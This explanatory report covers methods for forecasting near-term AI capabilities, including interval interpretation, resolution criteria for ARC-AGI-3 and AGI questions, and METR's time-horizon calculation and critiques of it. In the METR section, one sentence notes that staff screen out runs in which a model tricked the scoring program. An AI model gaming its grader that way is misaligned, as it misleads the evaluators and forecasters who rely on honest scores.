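# Forecasting near-term AI capabilities: methods, evidence standards, and social and economic factors

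## What an AI capability forecast says and who relies on it

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some future date. Companies, government bodies, academic researchers and amateurs all make them. A near-term forecast is for a date between a few months and about five years away, and it usually includes a probability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind such forecasts, lists several forms of evidence: probability estimates from experts, extrapolated test scores, trends in computing power, and models of AI performance tested on past data.

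Most of these forecasts concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by using computers to gradually adjust billions of numbers inside it, so that its output improves on huge quantities of text and practice problems. Training and running a model both take a great deal of calculation, which is called compute and counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. An AI agent is a model that a developer lets act by itself, for instance by giving it a goal and control of a computer. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools that can act on their own and might therefore assist human workers or replace them.

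In this field, a capability is something an AI system can do under stated test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The frontier is the most capable systems existing at a given time. Researchers mostly measure what frontier systems can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld, for example, consists of 361 small jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document, and a system's score is the share it completes. The best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over roughly the course of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. At that pace, a benchmark soon stops being useful, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations in general as falling behind the progress they are meant to measure.

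### The parts of a forecast

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for work on AI timelines, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The first was about the time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

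The forecast capability is completing, about half the time, programming tasks that would take a human expert new to the project 24 hours. The test conditions are those of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and maintains the set of tasks. Cotra pointed out that this part of the forecast has a weakness, because METR would have to write new, longer tasks before it could measure even 24 hours accurately, and adding them would change the mix. The deadline is 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on December 31. As evidence, Cotra used the established trend in task length and its latest value, 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The median forecast therefore implies a fivefold rise in a year, a specific rate that readers can dispute if they think it too fast or too slow.

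Whether a forecast comes true can depend on the test conditions. Cotra also predicted that an AI system would play Pokémon, or a video game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. That prediction would mean little without further terms, because a developer could train a model specially for the game or surround it with software that handles much of the task. Cotra therefore allowed no special fine-tuning (extra training for a narrow purpose) and only a generic "scaffold", the software that connects a model to the game. Where cost might matter, Cotra assumed a budget similar to what a person would charge for the same task.

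### Medians, intervals and probabilities

Cotra's median of 24 hours means she thought the result was as likely to land above 24 hours as below. Her 20th percentile of 15 hours means she saw one chance in five of a result below 15, and her 80th percentile of 40 hours means she saw one chance in five of a result above 40. That leaves a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. Many forecasters instead publish an 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Readers can easily mistake a 60% interval for an 80% one, which makes the forecaster look more certain than he or she is.

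Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is almost even around its median of 24 when measured in ratios, since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24. In hours, it extends 9 below the median and 16 above. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions will give a range that extends further above the median in hours.

Some forecasts come as a spread of probabilities, from which the reader has to work out the median. In April 2026 traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, a market on a play-money prediction site, were betting on a single scale that Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks. The top score at the start of the year was 154. Their bets implied these probabilities:

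| Highest score in 2026 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 155 to 160 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 160 to 165 | 6% | 9.7% |
| 165 to 170 | 18% | 27.7% |
| 170 to 175 | 28% | 55.7% |
| 175 to 180 | 26% | 81.7% |
| 180 to 185 | 11% | 92.7% |
| 185 or more | 8% | 100.7% |

The probabilities add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the running total reaches 50% at about 174, which is the median. It reaches 10% just above 165 and 90% at about 184, so the 80% interval is roughly 165 to 184.

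Intervals for broader milestones can be very wide. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland used one model to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI system able to do the programming work of a leading AI company's best engineers. The median was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. After an update to the model a month later, the median was 2029 and the interval 2026 to 2052. Repeating only the original median of 2027 omits the one-in-ten chance Lifland gave to arrival after 2039.

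A forecaster gives a single probability for a yes-or-no event. Cotra gave about 80% to each of five predictions, including that an AI system would organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and that one would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra expected four of the five to come true, so one miss would not count against the forecast, but three would be a bad sign. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen, and judging it takes a batch of forecasts.

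A group forecast also requires combining individual forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the group figure in its yearly survey, where participants register their predictions in advance, is the median of their individual medians. This figure gives the middle forecaster's median but does not show how uncertain each participant was or how much their forecasts differed.

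### Capability, deployment and effect

People who seem to disagree about the future of AI are often predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability exists as soon as any AI system has it, probably inside the company that developed the system. Deployment follows when the capability becomes part of widely used products or working routines. The last stage begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. On this account, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

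People disagree about how long the gaps between stages will last. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They also note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In a February 2026 interview reported by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data center could exist in one to two years. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one, two or conceivably five years later.

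People who predict test scores well may not predict use well. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the year ahead, and Epoch AI later analysed their answers. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The same group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was nearer $6.4 billion. But even tripling the better figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

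Economic effects are even harder to agree on. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less about the pace of AI progress. Even a very good capability forecast would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved. Public lists often mix predictions about capabilities, adoption and economic effects. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, for example, arranges 123 crowd predictions in a single sequence by date, including AI matching an average accountant at tax preparation, AI replacing most call-center workers, and American GDP per person growing 15% in a year.

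There is a further gap within the first stage, because companies finish models well before they release them and may never release some. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen unnamed sources that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. The size of the gap rests on these sources, but there is public evidence that it exists, since a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The public frontier, which counts only released systems, can therefore trail the actual frontier by a margin that outsiders cannot measure. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a prediction that an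 AI system able to do some task "will exist" might come true while the same prediction about released systems failed.

### Why the near term is different

Many near-term forecasts resolve soon enough for people to learn from the results, which gives them a practical advantage over predictions of general human-level AI. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With most of the year left, the experts could already see that their forecast was probably too low. Their median date for general human-level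 AI, if it arrives this century, was 2050, and no one can score that forecast for a long time.

Readers can also quickly check looser predictions. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed how ten of the January predictions stood on August 13, four and a half months before the deadline. Readers can check longer near-term forecasts in the same way, but later. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and by 2030 readers will be able to judge which came closest. Sarma and colleagues caution, however, that a good record over one year or five does not establish that the same methods work for an unprecedented event decades away.

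### Who relies on these forecasts

Governments need capability forecasts to write rules that will still fit in a few years. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. When the law passed, that applied to a handful of models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the EU's code of practice for such models cite estimates that hundreds will exceed the threshold within a few years, and they urge the European Commission to act. The Commission has to decide where to move the threshold, which depends on how fast training compute will grow.

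For an AI company, the pressing decision is how much compute to buy. Building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, Amodei said in the interview that Fortune reported, so Anthropic must commit money based on a guess about its revenue when the capacity becomes available. If the company bought enough compute for tenfold yearly growth and its revenue grew only fivefold, it would go bankrupt. Amodei accepts the risk of buying too little and being unable to serve all of Anthropic's customers.

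Investors have to decide whether to pay share prices that already assume large profits from AI. The Bank of England judged in a half-yearly report that valuations depend heavily on technology companies delivering those profits, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, is optimistic about the technology but warned in a speech that returns may take longer than markets expect, as reported in LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. An investor could therefore forecast every benchmark correctly and still lose money if profits arrive later than the share price assumed.

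Safety teams at AI companies must decide when stronger safeguards have to be ready. METR (2025) published example language that companies can adapt for their safety frameworks, including a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk. These teams need forecasts of the actual frontier, including unreleased models, because a dangerous capability can do harm inside a company before customers have access to it.

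A forecaster first words a question that events can settle and chooses a measure. The forecaster then extends the measure's trend, makes projections from funding, chips and research, and allows for technical obstacles, culture, law, and the gap between test scores and economic effect. The last steps are to consider expert and market forecasts, score old forecasts, and check the new one against standards of evidence.

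## Writing a question that events can settle

Suppose someone predicted in March 2026 that AI would solve ARC-AGI-3 by December. In December, one reader could fairly say the prediction had come true and another that it had failed, because nobody had agreed on what "solve" meant. To prevent such disputes, forecasters have to write resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether a forecast came true, before anyone knows the outcome.

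ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games on a grid of colored squares. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of four frontier models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

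The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level of a game, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where a human took 10 earns 1% for that level. An AI that finishes every level of every game with twice as many actions as the human earns 25% overall, so a score of 25% does not mean the AI completed a quarter of the games.

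### What "solved" leaves open

The first decision in writing a question is the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), published on November 18. Setting the threshold at 100% instead of 99% would have delayed the answer by more than two months. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI plays these games about as well as people do could choose 95% and lose very little information.

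The question also has to name the set of games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that ARC Prize uses to test frontier models, and 55 fully private ones that it reserves for a competition. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a question that asked only whether any system would score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would have resolved yes on the day the benchmark came out. ARC Prize defines beating the benchmark as human-level efficiency averaged across all the private games. Read strictly, that includes the 55 fully private games, on which it does not test frontier models.

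A single test can produce several published scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 98.6% and the published one gave 99.99%. For a different run of the same model, ARC Prize's table gave 62.7% and its co-founder François Chollet wrote 66% in a post. A question's criteria should therefore name one document and the date to read it.

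GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the test setup. ARC Prize at first tested every model with the same minimal software and no tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under those conditions because the software discarded the model's reasoning after each action, The Decoder reported. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this understated the model's ability. It had run the same model with software that kept earlier reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, but in September it tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the "Standard harness" and 99.9% on the "Provider Adapter harness".

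Both setups are reasonable. The standard one treats all companies alike, and the adapted one is closer to what customers get, since any developer can use the same features. But a forecaster should not compare a score from one with a score from the other. The Next Web notes that many outlets, itself included, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra scored 62.7% in the setup that gave Sol 7.8%.

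Here, then, are two fair wordings of "solved by December 2026":

- ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 95% for a released model on either of its setups. This came true in September.
- ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 95% for a released model on its standard setup. By early December this had not happened. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

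If a question also allows software written by outsiders, the result partly measures their skill. Researchers at Duke University built a setup that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

### Money, dates and changes to the test

ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in its table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. A forecaster who relied on the policy would have wrongly ruled out those runs, so the question should state its own cost limit. The limit can also decide the answer. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed. That run would not count if the question limited the cost to what a person would charge, as Cotra's predictions did.

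The terms that settle a question can be short, as ARC Prize's 2025 contest shows. To win the grand prize, an entry had to score at least 85% on the private tasks of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, at about $2.50 per task and without internet access, and none did.

The writer also has to choose whether the question's deadline applies to the date of the test or the date of publication. ARC Prize may publish a model's score up to 30 days after the model's release, so a model that passes the test in late December might not have a public score until January. ARC Prize also mainly tests public models, which makes its table a poor source for a question about the frontier that includes unreleased models.

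Finally, the benchmark may change. The Decoder reported that at launch an AI earned no extra credit for beating the human on a level, so a perfect total required matching human efficiency on every level. The April 20 rules give some extra credit, so a strong result on one level can make up for a weak result on another. ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so a question with a distant deadline may still be open after the test it depends on has been replaced.

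With those choices made, the question might read:

> Will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 95% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 for an AI model by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on December 31, 2026? The score must come from ARC Prize's own run on its Standard harness, as described in its testing policy on the day this question opens, with no web search, code execution or other added tools. The run may cost at most $50,000 at retail prices. The public must be able to buy access to the model by the deadline. The date of publication counts, whatever the date of the test. The source is the results table on ARC Prize's website as it stands on January 7, 2027. Scores that a developer announces do not count. If ARC Prize changes the games or the scoring rule, only scores under the version in force when this question opens count. If it stops publishing those scores before any model reaches 95%,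 the question is void.

The last sentence voids the question because a "no" caused by an event unrelated to AI progress would reward people who doubted that progress.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Dario Amodei made a much-quoted prediction without any such terms. On March 10, 2025, he described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript: Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). That range ended on September 10, 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes practically all of the code. He said programmers would still have to decide on the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

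Press coverage changed the prediction within days. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption said Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing all code in a year. The caption dropped the word "may", which had made the twelve-month part of the prediction impossible to prove wrong.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant or what counted as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the prediction a little over seven months after he made it, when the answer depended on the reading:

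| Reading of "the code" | Status after about seven months |
|---|---|
| All professional software | Missed, by more than at Anthropic alone |
| Lines merged into Anthropic's shared code | Missed, at roughly 50% |
| Lines merged by certain Anthropic teams | True for a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Possibly true, probably closer to 90% than 50% |

These are estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Amodei had already told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it applied to many teams and "not uniformly".

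Redwood Research expected the merged-code reading to come true nine to fifteen months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote 100% of their code. If that was true of Anthropic as a whole, Amodei was less than five months late on this reading. But the engineers' remarks came without a company-wide count, so they cannot establish whether it was.

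AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that grades public predictions, marks Amodei's prediction as missed. But John Gruber, who had saved it for a year expecting to laugh at it, concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". Both verdicts have support, since the prediction missed its deadline but events moved in the direction it described.

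One version of the question that events could settle is whether AI wrote at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code between August 10 and September 10, 2025. It would need to specify a published figure with a stated counting method as its source. Outsiders can only estimate the share without such a figure, and Redwood Research urged Anthropic to include one in a formal document, such as the report it issues with a new model.

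### General AI as a list of tests

"General AI" is even harder to pin down than "the code". Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, handles the phrase by replacing it with tests. One of its best-known questions has been open since January 2020. The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things:

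- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

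A "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it meets the criteria can settle the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author chooses two AI experts, and the three of them vote.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. He cited GPT-4.5 for conversation, GPT-3 for common sense and GPT-4 for the SAT, but the question requires one system that does everything. AI Forecast Ledger still listed the question as pending in September. That month, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, had needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3. The question can thus stay open partly because nobody has demonstrated one system on a decades-old Atari game.

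A question that defines AGI by a list of tasks could resolve too easily. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* argues that someone could train an existing model such as GPT-5 further on the listed tasks and satisfy the wording without making the model any more general.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces a harder Metaculus version, which requires, among other things, passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to identify the machine, and having the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car. An AI system that could do all office work but could not build the car would not qualify. In October 2025, the site's median date was October 2027 for the original question, now worded as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and June 2033 for the harder version. Anyone who quotes a Metaculus date for general AI should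 therefore say which question it answers.

### What precision costs

A forecast with precise criteria can be scored, but it may still be of little use to the person who needs it. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that most AI questions are not closely connected to a decision, and gives the example of a tournament question about how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030.

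The share of code that AI writes is fairly easy to define and count, but a software company could forecast it exactly and still hire the wrong number of programmers. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would less than double what engineers get done, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study from October in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it all.

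The company could ask a bundle of questions: what share of its merged code AI will write, how many hours its staff will spend reviewing each change, and how many finished features it will release. If the share rises while releases stay flat and review hours climb, the company will know that it is short of reviewers. It could add a conditional question, such as how many features it will release if it hires nobody. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* favors conditional questions because they bear directly on policy choices, but the company can score this one only if it does hire nobody.

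Bundles of questions take more work because each question needs its own criteria, and *Hurdles of using forecasting* warns that forecasters can find a string of similar questions dull. Some ideas also stay vague however many questions are asked about them, and the paper gives the example of AI "disempowering humanity".

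## Choosing a measure of capability

A forecasting question with exact resolution criteria still reveals little if its measure cannot register the progress being forecast. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best language model, GPT-3, scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020, and that GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and around then AI companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2023 that scores would reach 90% in 2025 would have learned almost nothing about how much AI had improved.

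MMLU had reached saturation, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separated systems. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate them. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and an even weaker model would have scored about the same. A forecaster therefore needs a measure on which scores can keep rising until the forecast's deadline, and scores can rise quickly. MMLU's lead author helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% on it in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026, when Lee guessed that models might begin to saturate it in a year or two. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

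A measure also needs a steady unit, so that equal gains mean roughly equal progress. Points on MMLU are not a steady unit. If the true ceiling is 93.5%, GPT-4 was 7.1 points short of it and GPT-4.1 was 3.3 points short, so the newer model made less than half as many avoidable mistakes but scored only 3.8 points higher. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that every benchmark has some version of this problem, because a small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. On this view, scores can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are, and a forecaster cannot use scores alone to tell whether progress is speeding up.

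Scores can also rise without a matching rise in ability through contamination, which occurs when a model's training text includes a benchmark's answers. The model can then recall the answers instead of working them out. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. Secrecy also takes some effort. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, before METR can test an open-source model, it has to find a company that will run the model without keeping any record of the private tasks.

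Finally, the score has to track the ability the forecaster cares about. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained problems with answers a computer can check, while much human work involves other people, shifting goals and results whose quality is open to dispute. Forecasters now often use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which avoid some of the faults of a single test. Both have more room for scores to rise and a steadier unit than MMLU, but their link to ordinary work is weaker.

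### How METR calculates a time horizon

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different models on one scale. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours.

METR first times people on the tasks it gives to AI. The task suite it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is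 the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70, because the slowest person has more influence on it. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded.

The second step is to run the model six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program or reached its text limit. The calculation does not use the time the AI takes, so a time horizon of two hours does not mean that the AI works for two hours. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

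The third step is to fit a curve to the results. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 256 minutes | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each time the tasks become four times longer, the odds fall to a quarter, so each doubling of length halves the odds. A logistic curve assumes a constant rule of this kind. In symbols, with p for the chance of success, t for human time in minutes, and natural logarithms on the left:

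log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The number a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. In the example, a is about 4.16 and b is about 0.69, and the curve passes exactly through all three points. Real results are scattered, so a computer searches for the values of a and b that fit them best.

The last step is to calculate the model's time horizons. At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) is a / b, or 6, and the 50% time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂(t) is (4.16 − 1.39) / 0.69, or 4, and the 80% time horizon is 2⁴, or 16 minutes.

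The gap between the 50% and 80% figures can be much wider. METR's first published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, which Cotra started from, and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that the model's odds of success fell by only about a third with each doubling of task length. It solved some long tasks and failed some short ones. The 50% figure was a record at the time, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so forecasters who chose different success rates would have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI had advanced.

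A model with a 50% success rate tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted by a simple logistic model with independent runs. An AI agent that has just failed a task is therefore likely to fail if it tries again.

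### Are hours a steady unit?

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

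Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight-line method did, on all twelve of their measures. The difference mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. A forecaster can therefore keep using METR's recent figures, but should be careful about inferring a speed-up or slowdown from the period when time horizons passed through the 2-to-15-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than a day.

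METR's testers lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long the same work takes an expert who knows the project.

Unlike an exam score, a time horizon has no upper limit, but METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate it well. By February 2026, it had few such tasks for the best models. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The model appeared to be well above the earlier trend, but nobody could tell whether that was real progress or noise.

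METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described Time Horizon 1.1 as "nearly saturated" a month after METR had introduced it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also points out that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it.

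### Witkin's objections

The writer Nathan Witkin thinks the problems are much deeper than a shortage of long tasks. In his January 2026 essay *Against the METR graph*, he argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's original paper listed several ways they differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and the environment changes little unless the AI acts. METR scored the tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, and none of the models in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

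METR concedes most of the factual points. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons differed. This supports using the measure to track the pace of progress on checkable tasks, but not the popular reading, which METR also rejects, that an eight-hour time horizon means AI can do a day of anyone's work.

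The second complaint concerns the human testers. Most of METR's original tasks longer than a minute came from a collection called HCAST. Its creators recruited 140 people, mainly through METR employees' professional network. METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. Witkin says nobody can generalize from so few people, drawn from one social circle, to software engineers as a whole.

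He adds that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. The bonuses he describes weaken this point. The tester who succeeded fastest received a bonus of the hourly rate times the average time on the task. At $100 an hour on a task that averaged four hours, that was $400, as much as the tester would have earned by taking four more hours. Someone with no hope of finishing first would have had less reason to hurry.

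*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to test how much the human timings matter. It allows for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks that no human completed. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a figure of 10 hours could really be about 4 hours or 23. Counting failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone suggest.

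The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's earlier estimate was seven months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, and 10% of that is about three weeks. The doubling time moved so little because a bias in testers' speed distorts the trend only if it changes with task length. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, a rise from 2 hours to 4 hours would really be a rise from 1 hour to 2, which is still one doubling. ErnestScribbler suggests that the bias might change with task length, because stronger testers may have done the harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and time horizons would really be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

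Witkin's sampling objection is therefore strong against quoting a time horizon as an exact number of hours, but much weaker against using only the growth rate.

His third complaint is contamination. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, and Witkin checked how many of these were in the part of HCAST used for time horizons. He could identify 35 of the 46 families of related tasks in that part. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models could therefore have seen many of the tasks in training, though this doesn't show that they memorized the answers. The uncertainty is still a problem for forecasters because contamination can raise success on some tasks and not others, which changes the shape of the fitted curve as well as its position.

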